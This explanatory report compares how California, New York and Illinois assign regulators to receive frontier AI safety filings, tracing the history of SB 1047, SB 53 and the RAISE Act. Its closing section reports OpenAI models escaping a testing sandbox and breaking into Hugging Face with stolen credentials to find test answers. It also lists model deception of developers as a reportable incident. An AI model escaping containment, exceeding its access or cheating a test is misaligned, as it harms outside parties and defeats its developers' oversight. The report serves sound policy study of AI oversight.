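# Which State Body Should Receive Frontier AI Safety Reports? The Choice of Regulator in US State Bills

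## What must AI developers report to a state, and who could receive it?

Frontier AI safety laws are US state statutes that require the companies building the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to notify the state of dangerous incidents. Three states have enacted one. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) that December, and a follow-up bill rewrote it in March 2026. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) became law in July 2026. As of early December 2026, only the California law is in force. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's rules on disclosure to the state and whistleblower protections also take effect that day, and its rules on safety frameworks and audits follow a year later, according to the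 law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Each law also has to name the public bodies that will run it. California chose its Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), New York a new office inside its Department of Financial Services (DFS), and Illinois its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS) together with the attorney general. The choice of body is one of the clearer differences between laws that are otherwise very similar. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three "substantially harmonized", and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

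### Who the laws cover, and which dangers

The core definitions are nearly the same in the three texts: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California statute; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which turn a raw model into a usable product. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have most of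 the duties, and the million-dollar civil penalties apply only to them.

The computing threshold of 10^26 operations goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Using outside estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above the threshold as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise discloses that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, stayed under the threshold. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), adds that Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning, so counting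 it, as the statutes do, would not put those models over the threshold.

A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as one of its models crosses the threshold, but it must report incidents only for its frontier models. California and Illinois encourage reports about smaller models without requiring them. Because the threshold affects what a state will hear about, a bill must assign someone to check whether it still fits the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested, called thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools" and urged policymakers to build in ways of revising them.

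The laws define catastrophic risk by scale and conduct. The scale test requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The conduct test requires that the model do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The statute requires both tests to be met, although the summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as alternatives. A model that stole $20 million without human oversight would therefore meet only the conduct test. The laws exclude harm from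 information that is already publicly accessible in similar form, lawful federal activity, and falls in a company's share value.

What a developer must report is a critical safety incident, and the laws recognize four:

- unauthorized access to, or tampering with or theft of, a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
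- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Most of this list describes disasters that have already hurt someone. A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights by a foreign intelligence service on the basis of the theft alone. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, points out that models have already gained unauthorized access to external databases. On a plain reading, a developer must report such a break-in only if the damage reaches catastrophic scale, if someone is physically hurt after the developer loses control, or if the model also deceived the developer. Only the deception clause requires a report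 before any harm occurs, and it is probably the hardest of the four to apply because someone has to judge what the model was doing and how much the risk rose.

### What goes on a website and what goes to the state

Developers must publish much of what these laws require themselves, rather than send it to a government office. A large frontier developer must post a safety framework on its website covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it secures model weights, when it brings in outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models it uses only inside the company. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and a large one must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Developers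 may black out trade secrets or security-sensitive passages in these documents if they describe what they removed and why.

A developer can publish its framework without a state body to receive it, because journalists, researchers and rival companies can read it as easily as an official can. Filings, however, need a body to receive them.

| Document | Who provides it | Where it goes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
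| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Public website | Yearly review; changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Public website | On or before a model's release |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers; the public may also report | The state | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
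| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | The state | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| Disclosure statement (a form of registration) | Large frontier developers, in New York and Illinois | The state, which publishes a list of filers | Every two years in New York; yearly in Illinois |
| Whistleblower report | Employees who work on safety risks, in California and Illinois | State or federal authorities, or managers | Any time |
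| Audit report | Large frontier developers, in Illinois from 2028 | Public website and the state, with redactions | Within 30 days of receipt |

The internal-use summary condenses the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks from running its models inside the company, perhaps long before any release. The disclosure statement lists names, addresses, major owners and three contact people. New York has no whistleblower provision. The legislature removed one from an early draft, which CSIS considers a missed opportunity.

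If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an "appropriate" authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. This authority need not be the body that receives ordinary reports, so speed alone does not justify sending ordinary reports to an emergency agency.

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws, so outsiders cannot demand them. The receiving body may share incident reports with other parts of government. The choice of body deserves attention mainly because no journalist or academic could notice if its staff misread a report.

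Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments need a way to learn what goes wrong after release, because even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm. They added that existing regulators could handle many of the problems that reports uncover, perhaps without any new AI-specific authority, and that the process would show where gaps remain. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as requiring companies to produce the evidence, since they hold most of the technical knowledge, and empowering public bodies to verify it. Both accounts require the receiving body to examine the reports as well as store them.

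### The several jobs of a regulator

The regulator's role in these statutes consists of at least five jobs, which a legislature can give to different bodies.

Whoever receives the filings must build a reporting channel for companies and the public, and restrict internal-use summaries to staff who need them. Someone must also review the filings. All three laws require officials to review developers' incident reports but make it optional to review reports from the public. None requires officials to review the internal-use summaries, although those could be a state's earliest sign of trouble.

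Rulemaking is the power to fill in a statute's details with regulations that bind companies. The RAISE Act authorizes the DFS office to consider extra reporting requirements and to write whatever rules it needs to implement the law. SB 53 lets Cal OES adopt regulations only to designate federal reporting standards that a developer may follow instead of the state's.

Advising the legislature on a law's definitions is a weaker power than changing them by regulation. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can change them. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

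The last job is investigating and penalizing violations, which is done by the enforcing body, as distinct from the receiving body. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the large civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation in California and, in New York and Illinois, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York and Illinois agencies may also impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, on a company that fails to file its disclosure statement.

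Drafters can change which body receives reports while leaving the rest of a bill nearly unchanged. In a single session, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (SB 3312) would have sent incident reports to IEMA-OHS, while its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (HB 4799) would have sent them to the attorney general. The bills' official summaries otherwise match almost phrase for phrase, including the state technology department's job of reviewing definitions.

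### The candidates

The attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor in most states, including California, New York and Illinois. The office sues on the state's behalf, often in consumer protection cases, and its staff are mostly lawyers and investigators.

An emergency management agency plans for disasters and coordinates the response to them, such as wildfires and earthquakes in California or floods and tornadoes in Illinois. The governor appoints its director, subject to confirmation by the state senate. The agency routinely handles sensitive information and works with police and federal agencies, but it does not normally supervise software companies.

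A technology department manages the state government's own computer systems. In its analysis of an earlier AI bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee said the Department of Technology's existing duties included making sure that state IT services are efficient and effective. That work is very different from judging whether a private company's model could help build a weapon. An operations agency, such as California's Government Operations Agency, oversees such administrative departments. Governors appoint the heads of both.

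New York's financial regulator, DFS, licenses and examines banks, insurers and cryptocurrency businesses. The governor appoints its superintendent with the state senate's consent. Of the existing agencies on this list, DFS has the most practice reading confidential filings from large companies, though those filings concern a different kind of risk.

The remaining option is a dedicated office that the legislature creates mainly to oversee AI developers. It could be independent, with a method of appointment set by the bill, or part of a department. New York's office reports to the DFS superintendent. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) originally placed a Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, but the bill's author dropped the division before Newsom vetoed the bill. A dedicated office can hire for the task from the start, but it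 needs to find money and staff before it can read any reports.

### How a state bill becomes law

A legislator introduces a bill in one chamber, and the leadership sends it to one or more policy committees, which specialize in subjects such as technology or the courts. Committee members hear supporters and opponents, amend the text and vote on whether to advance it. A bill that would cost the state money usually goes to a fiscal committee as well. The choice of regulator matters there because a new office needs salaries, while an existing agency may claim it can do the work within its current budget. The full chamber then votes, and the second chamber repeats the process. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must approve the changes.

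A bill's substance can change late in the legislative process. Assembly amendments of September 5, 2025 recast California's SB 53 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, according to the state senate's final floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025). The Senate accepted the changes eight days later by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

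Illinois's SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill about predatory loans, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* then replaced everything after the enacting clause with an AI safety law. The Senate passed the new version on May 21, 2026, and the legislature finished work on it on May 29. SB 3312, which had carried the same title, went back to the Senate's assignments committee on May 22.

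A bill that passes both chambers goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislatures can override a veto with a supermajority, but they rarely do, so a governor's objections strongly influence a bill while the legislature is still considering it.

New York governors can also use a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will promptly pass a second one with changes they have already agreed on. Hochul did this with the RAISE Act. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved the bill on December 19, 2025, on the condition that the legislature pass the agreed changes. She signed the second bill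 on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That bill repealed and replaced the entire article that both chambers had passed the previous June, including the provisions on who would administer the law.

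## Why did California's SB 1047 propose a new division and then drop it?

California's first attempt at a frontier AI safety law, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), would have given the state work that none of its agencies did. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and it proposed a new office, the Frontier Model Division (FMD), to do that work. In August, after complaints that a new division would add too much overhead, Wiener removed it and split its main duties between the Government Operations Agency and the attorney general. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

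SB 1047 required more of developers than the three later laws do, so it would have given a regulator more work. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, the forerunner of today's safety framework, and be able to shut the model down. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition of a reportable incident was also broader than today's, and included any theft of a model's weights that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been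 injured.

### A division inside the Department of Technology

An early version of the bill placed the division in the Department of Technology. The division could charge developers fees and would deposit them in its own fund, but it could spend the money only if the legislature appropriated it.

For the first hearing, on April 2, legislative staff summarized the division's duties in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The division would:

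- review developers' annual certifications and advise the attorney general on possible violations;
- issue guidance, standards and best practices for models with hazardous capabilities;
- accredit outside firms to certify that developers followed those standards;
- publish anonymized versions of the incident reports it received;
- run confidential forums where competing developers could share risk-management practices without breaking antitrust law;
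- draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people whom a model had injured;
- advise the legislature on AI bills when asked.

The power to issue guidance was probably the most important of these. Under the April version, a developer had to determine before training whether it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities. In making that determination, it had to incorporate all "covered guidance", which included guidance from the division and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, as well as recognized industry practice. The division would therefore have helped write the standard that a court later applied to a developer's conduct.

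Developers would have certified their own compliance under penalty of perjury. The division could have read a certification and alerted the attorney general, who alone could sue, but it could not have approved or blocked a model, so it would not have been a licensing body. Assembly staff evidently thought the public had misunderstood this, because their later analyses stressed that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime".

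The most direct case for a division is in the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Staff wrote that the division would provide "continuous oversight and enforcement" of developers' protocols, and that its oversight of audits and certifications would make developers more accountable. An attorney general usually acts after something has gone wrong, but a division with its own staff could have read the filings every year, whether or not anyone had complained.

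Three Senate committees approved the bill with no votes against it, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on May 21, with the proposed division still in the text.

### A move to the Government Operations Agency

The Assembly moved the division out of the Department of Technology. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), prepared for the committee's June 18 hearing, proposed placing it in the Government Operations Agency under a new Board of Frontier Models. The department is part of that agency, so the division moved up one level in the same hierarchy. The legislature then specified in the bill that the board would be independent of the department.

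The board would have five members. The governor would appoint one from the open-source community (developers who release their models for anyone to use and modify), one from the AI industry and one from academia, all subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each appoint one.

The same amendments gave the division a substantial new power. From 2027, it would update the definition of a "covered model" by regulation, setting how much computing power brought a model under the law. Only the legislature could change the $100 million cost requirement, so the division could not have extended the law to models that cost less. The committee also recorded that the structure was unfinished, and Wiener had promised to keep working on the board's structure and responsibilities.

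The July 3 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) was the last to include the division. By then the division had lost some of its authority. Developers only had to "consider" its guidance, whereas the April version had required them to incorporate it. The July amendments also replaced the accreditation scheme for auditors with advice on how to conduct an audit.

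Amendments since April had added other duties, some of which had little to do with paperwork. The division was to describe which kinds of AI event would probably amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. It would also appoint a committee to advise the governor on when to proclaim one. A second committee would deal with open-source AI, including possible tax credits for its developers. Giving so many duties to an office that did not yet exist may have made it easier to press the complaint about overhead.

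### What the division would have cost

The Government Operations Agency expected to spend between $5 million and $10 million a year on the division and the board together, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis for its August 7 hearing. The Senate's fiscal committee had earlier reported only that the Department of Technology expected "significant" one-time and continuing costs.

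Another large expense in SB 1047 was CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. The Department of Technology expected it to cost about $7.5 million in its first year and $7.4 million a year afterwards. The Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, might need from the high hundreds of thousands to the low millions of dollars a year for enforcement. The committee presented these figures alongside a forecast from the Legislative Analyst's Office that the state's General Fund faced a structural deficit in the tens of billions.

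Fees could eventually have covered the division's costs. If five developers had shared an annual budget of $5 million to $10 million, each would have paid $1 million to $2 million, or 1 to 2 percent of the minimum cost of training a single covered model. But at first there might have been no developers to charge. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the legislature that models above the threshold "do not yet publicly exist", so taxpayers would probably have had to fund the division's first years.

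Hiring was harder than the budget suggests. The Department of Technology warned that private employers often paid generative AI specialists two or three times a public salary, and could add bonuses and stock. For that reason, its own estimates relied heavily on consultants. The committee's staff expected the Government Operations Agency to face the same difficulty, so even a funded division might have struggled to find people able to judge a developer's safety tests.

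It is unclear how much money the state would have saved by dropping the division. In their analysis of the August version, staff replaced the estimate of $5 million to $10 million with an "unknown but potentially significant amount" for running the board and writing regulations. Some of the division's expense would have moved to the Department of Justice, which would have had to keep and review developers' compliance statements. Staff used the same phrase to describe the department's costs.

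### Who objected, and why Wiener gave way

The fullest explanation of the change comes from Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another co-sponsor of the bill. He wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the division was dropped "in response to feedback from stakeholders who worried about excessive institutional overhead", but he did not name those stakeholders.

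Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had openly asked for the change. It wrote to Wiener in July 2024 proposing amendments that included removing the division. The company wanted the state to hold developers responsible for catastrophes that happened and to prescribe less about safety measures beforehand. A division that wrote safety standards fitted poorly with that approach. The August amendments also moved toward Anthropic's position on penalties by limiting civil penalties for breaches of developers' safety duties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

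The trade associations mainly objected to parts of the bill other than the division. In letters excerpted in the committee analyses, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained of vague duties, heavy penalties and liability for other people's misuse of a model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the dangers imaginary and predicted that the bill would entrench the largest companies. The industry coalition had raised an objection more relevant to the division's work in an earlier letter. It argued that NIST was already writing guidelines for large models and that a state standard would cause confusion. But this objection applied to any state body that issued guidance, so removing the division did not address it. The startup investor Y Combinator also registered its opposition, but the list of opponents does not include reasons.

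Wiener presented the amendment as a simplification. His announcement noted that the attorney general had always been the bill's enforcer, so removing the division would do little to weaken the state's power to act against a reckless developer. The July text supports his account of who could sue, since it let the attorney general enforce the whole act and gave the Labor Commissioner a role only in whistleblower cases. According to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener conceded that the changes did not include everything stakeholders had requested, but said they addressed the industry's core concerns.

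The timing suggests that money mattered too. On August 7, the Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file, where it holds costly bills for a later decision. Eight days later, it voted 11 to 3 to release the bill, on condition that the amendments removing the division were adopted. Calvin's account does not mention the state budget, though "institutional overhead" could mean both expense and red tape.

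### Where each duty went

Calvin wrote that the Government Operations Agency had taken over the division's three most important responsibilities: adjusting the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The final text confirms the move but omits several of the division's other duties.

| Duty | July 3 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Receive incident reports within 72 hours | Division | Attorney general |
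| Receive annual compliance filings | Division | Attorney general |
| Review those filings and publish a summary of findings | Division | No one |
| Publish anonymized incident reports | Division | No one |
| Receive safety and security protocols | Division, in full | Attorney general and the public, with redactions; attorney general may ask for the full text |
| Update the computing thresholds | Division | Government Operations Agency, with board approval |
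| Issue safety guidance | Division | Government Operations Agency, with board approval |
| Set standards for audits | Division, as advice | Government Operations Agency, as binding rules, with board approval |
| Advise the attorney general on violations | Division | No one |
| Advise on AI emergencies | Division and a committee it appoints | No one |
| Charge developers fees | Division | No one |
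| Draft model jury instructions | Division | No one |
| Sue violators | Attorney general; Labor Commissioner in some whistleblower cases | Attorney general |

The final text would have given the attorney general a large set of technical documents but removed the technical adviser who was supposed to help interpret them, without providing another source of expertise. It did not require the office to review the annual statements, although the fiscal analysts assumed that the office would do so. A lawyer in the Department of Justice, perhaps with hired consultants, would have had to decide whether a developer's account of its own tests was credible.

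The new arrangement also separated the reports from the rulemaking. The Government Operations Agency had to consider, when setting the computing threshold, how much computing power had gone into models already identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm. Much of the relevant evidence would have been in compliance statements and incident reports, which went to the attorney general, and the final text contained no procedure for passing them to the agency. The agency could read the redacted protocols and audit reports that developers published, but the division would have held all of this material.

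The change gave the state more power over audits. The division could only have advised auditors, whereas the agency's rules would bind them, and the attorney general could seek penalties from an auditor who knowingly misrepresented a material fact. However, annual audits would start in January 2026, a year before the agency's January 2027 deadline for issuing the rules.

The amended bill kept the board and expanded it from five members to nine. The governor's five appointees would now include experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, alongside the open-source and industry members. The Speaker would appoint two academics with AI expertise, and the Senate Rules Committee would choose two members. No member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. The board would no longer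 supervise a division, but regulations and guidance would need its approval to take effect.

SB 1047 therefore still contained a dedicated office after August. Its board had more specialists, but the bill no longer provided for the staff who would have read the filings. Opponents of a new AI regulator had got only part of what they wanted.

### The final votes and the veto

Removing the division did not widen the bill's support. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 votes to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Only one senator had voted against the bill in May. Of the nine who voted no in August, six had not voted in May and two had switched from yes. The version they opposed was milder on most points than the one the Senate had passed in May.

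Organized opposition had also grown. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April 2 hearing, which CalMatters also reproduces, listed nine opponents, all of them business groups. The Senate's list of August 28 had more than 100, many of them small startups, along with San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Many opponents had not withdrawn after the concession. Some may have registered before the amendments and never updated their position, so we can't tell from the list how many objected to the revised text.

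Newsom's veto message gives little sign that the choice of regulator troubled him. He mentioned the board once, in his opening description of the bill, as "a state entity" that would oversee the development of large models. He did not criticize the board's cost, membership or powers, or object to sending reports to the attorney general.

He objected to the bill's choice of which models to cover. A law that covered only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, he wrote, because smaller, more specialized ones might prove equally dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He accepted much of the rest in principle, including safety protocols, severe and enforceable consequences for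 bad actors, and the possibility of California acting alone.

Newsom's point that a framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" does bear on the regulator's powers. SB 1047 let the Government Operations Agency revise the computing threshold every year, but the agency could not replace computing power with another measure of danger or lower the $100 million cost requirement. The August amendments added another limit that no agency could change, a $10 million minimum for developers who fine-tune an existing model. A regulator with wider rulemaking powers might have addressed Newsom's complaint better, but it would have alarmed critics who already thought the division was excessive.

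Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he left out of his veto message. The effect of dropping the division also can't be isolated, because Wiener changed the penalties, the perjury provision and the legal standard of care in the same set of amendments, and he kept the board. Dropping the division addressed a specific complaint about overhead but was not enough to get the bill signed, and Newsom's stated reasons would have applied equally to a version that kept the division. The following year he signed SB 1047's successor, SB 53, which has neither a division nor a board but also drops many of the earlier bill's requirements for developers.

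## Why does California send incident reports to its emergency services office?

SB 53 divides California's oversight of frontier developers among existing agencies. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the confidential filings, the attorney general sues violators, and the Department of Technology advises on definitions. Legislators publicly explained little about why an emergency agency should receive the filings. The arrangement had its first real test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organizations' systems while the companies were training or testing them. Cal OES concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the best-known of these break-ins.

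### How SB 53 divides the work

| Body | What it receives | What it must do | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Incident reports; internal-use summaries | Run the reporting channel; review developers' incident reports; summarize incidents each year | Review reports from the public; pass on incident reports; accept an equivalent federal reporting rule |
| Attorney general | Whistleblower reports | Summarize whistleblower reports each year | Sue for up to $1 million per violation; pass on whistleblower and incident reports |
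| Department of Technology | No filings from developers | Recommend each year whether to update the definitions | No further powers |

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are at imminent risk. The report to Cal OES need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to, and the section of the law on incident reports gives Cal OES no power to demand further details. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes the required information as "the scantest".

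Both Cal OES and the attorney general can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Cal OES does not have to pass anything on, even to the attorney general, who alone can sue. If Cal OES staff saw no violation in a report, the attorney general might never learn of the report.

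The rule on sharing does not expressly let Cal OES forward internal-use summaries, which it must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing. They argue that assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and that the federal government would often have to act on it.

The Department of Technology may also lack evidence for its yearly recommendations on definitions, which are first due by January 1, 2027. Developers send it nothing, so it will have to rely on published documents and whatever Cal OES chooses to share. The final version of SB 1047 had a similar gap, because the agency adjusting the computing threshold would not have received the incident reports.

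The public records exemption also covers whistleblower reports, so outsiders will probably learn about both kinds of report mainly through annual summaries, which start in 2027. Cal OES will write the summary on incidents, and the attorney general will write the one on whistleblowers. The law requires the information in both to be anonymized and aggregated. This will be difficult if only a few companies file reports, since any description detailed enough to be useful could identify the company.

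### When a federal rule can replace the state's

Cal OES has one rulemaking power under SB 53, and using it could reduce the number of incident reports it receives. It may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare to Cal OES that it will follow the federal standard, and it satisfies the state's incident reporting rules as long as it does.

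The federal document does not have to require any report to California, so a developer could report only to a federal agency. Cal OES would then learn of the incident only if federal officials shared it. California would keep some power over the developer, because breaking the federal standard would count as a violation of SB 53. Even guidance that is not legally binding could qualify for designation, and it would then bind any developer that had chosen to follow it. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the document stops meeting the conditions.

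This option covers only incident reporting. The duty to send internal-use summaries is in a different section of the law, so Cal OES should continue to receive those whatever the federal government does.

There may have been nothing to designate so far. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told legislators on August 10, 2026, that the federal government had not yet provided a nationwide framework for catastrophic AI risk, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

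### How Cal OES got the job

The version of SB 53 dated September 5, 2025, which the legislature passed eight days later, named Cal OES as the recipient of incident reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), is the most useful record of how the bill reached that form. It lists the main changes since the committee approved an earlier draft in July.

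One of those changes gave Cal OES part of its present role. The earlier draft's public disclosure rules covered developers' risk assessments for internally used models. The amendments removed these assessments from the rules and instead required developers to send confidential summaries of them to Cal OES. The list does not mention a new recipient for incident reports, so it does not show which body would have received them under the July draft.

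The July draft still let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The committee recorded that legislators removed this power "to address opposition concerns" and replaced it with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology.

The same round of concessions narrowed the bill in other ways. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. They also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. That change became very important the following summer. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee still listed the Silicon Valley Leadership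 Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, but cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

The committee's summary gives no reason for choosing Cal OES, perhaps partly because of the late timetable. The committee heard the amended bill on September 11, six days after the date of the new text. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses for two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

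Several facts may explain the choice of Cal OES, though none of them establishes who proposed it or why. Cal OES already had a cybersecurity center with links to the FBI and other federal agencies, and using it avoided the "institutional overhead" that critics had complained of in SB 1047. Cal OES also answers to the governor, while voters elect the attorney general separately. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he had "worked very hard with the governor" on a bill that Newsom would sign, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

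### The reporting channel in 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The reporting channel belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), a unit of Cal OES that works to protect the state's infrastructure, economy and computer networks from cyberattacks. The unit's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a secure portal that accepts incident reports from developers and the public, as well as internal-use summaries.

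Snow described the internal-use summaries in terms of the center's usual work, saying they would help it identify "risk patterns which threat actors may seek to exploit". That use is reasonable but narrow, because the summaries must also cover dangers that come from the model itself, such as a model circumventing its developer's oversight, where there may be no outside attacker. Snow recognized this difference when he told legislators that "there was no attacker" in any of the summer's break-ins.

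Seven months after the law took effect, the center was still working out how to handle serious reports. Snow said it was establishing standard operating procedures so that the state would have clear response options and involve the right agencies. After the summer's incidents, it had also briefed frontier developers on their reporting obligations and scheduled more meetings.

Neither Snow's opening statement nor the center's web page gives a budget or staff count for this work. The author list of *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, offers a small sign of recruitment. Michael Chen did his part of the study at the University of Oxford and has since moved to Cal OES.

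The number of reports is also unclear. When Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any had come in through the portal, he gave no number, but replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the recent incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the reporting threshold. He said that Cal OES "can receive" quarterly internal-use summaries, but not whether any had arrived, although two quarters had passed by then. (Developers may set another reasonable schedule if they tell Cal OES in writing.) At the same hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Cal OES's first annual summary should show more clearly how many incidents it has reviewed.

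### Why the summer's break-ins were not reportable

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on July 16, 2026, that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had switched off some of their safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

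According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that could fetch outside software. They used it to move from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. After inferring that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, they broke into it, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

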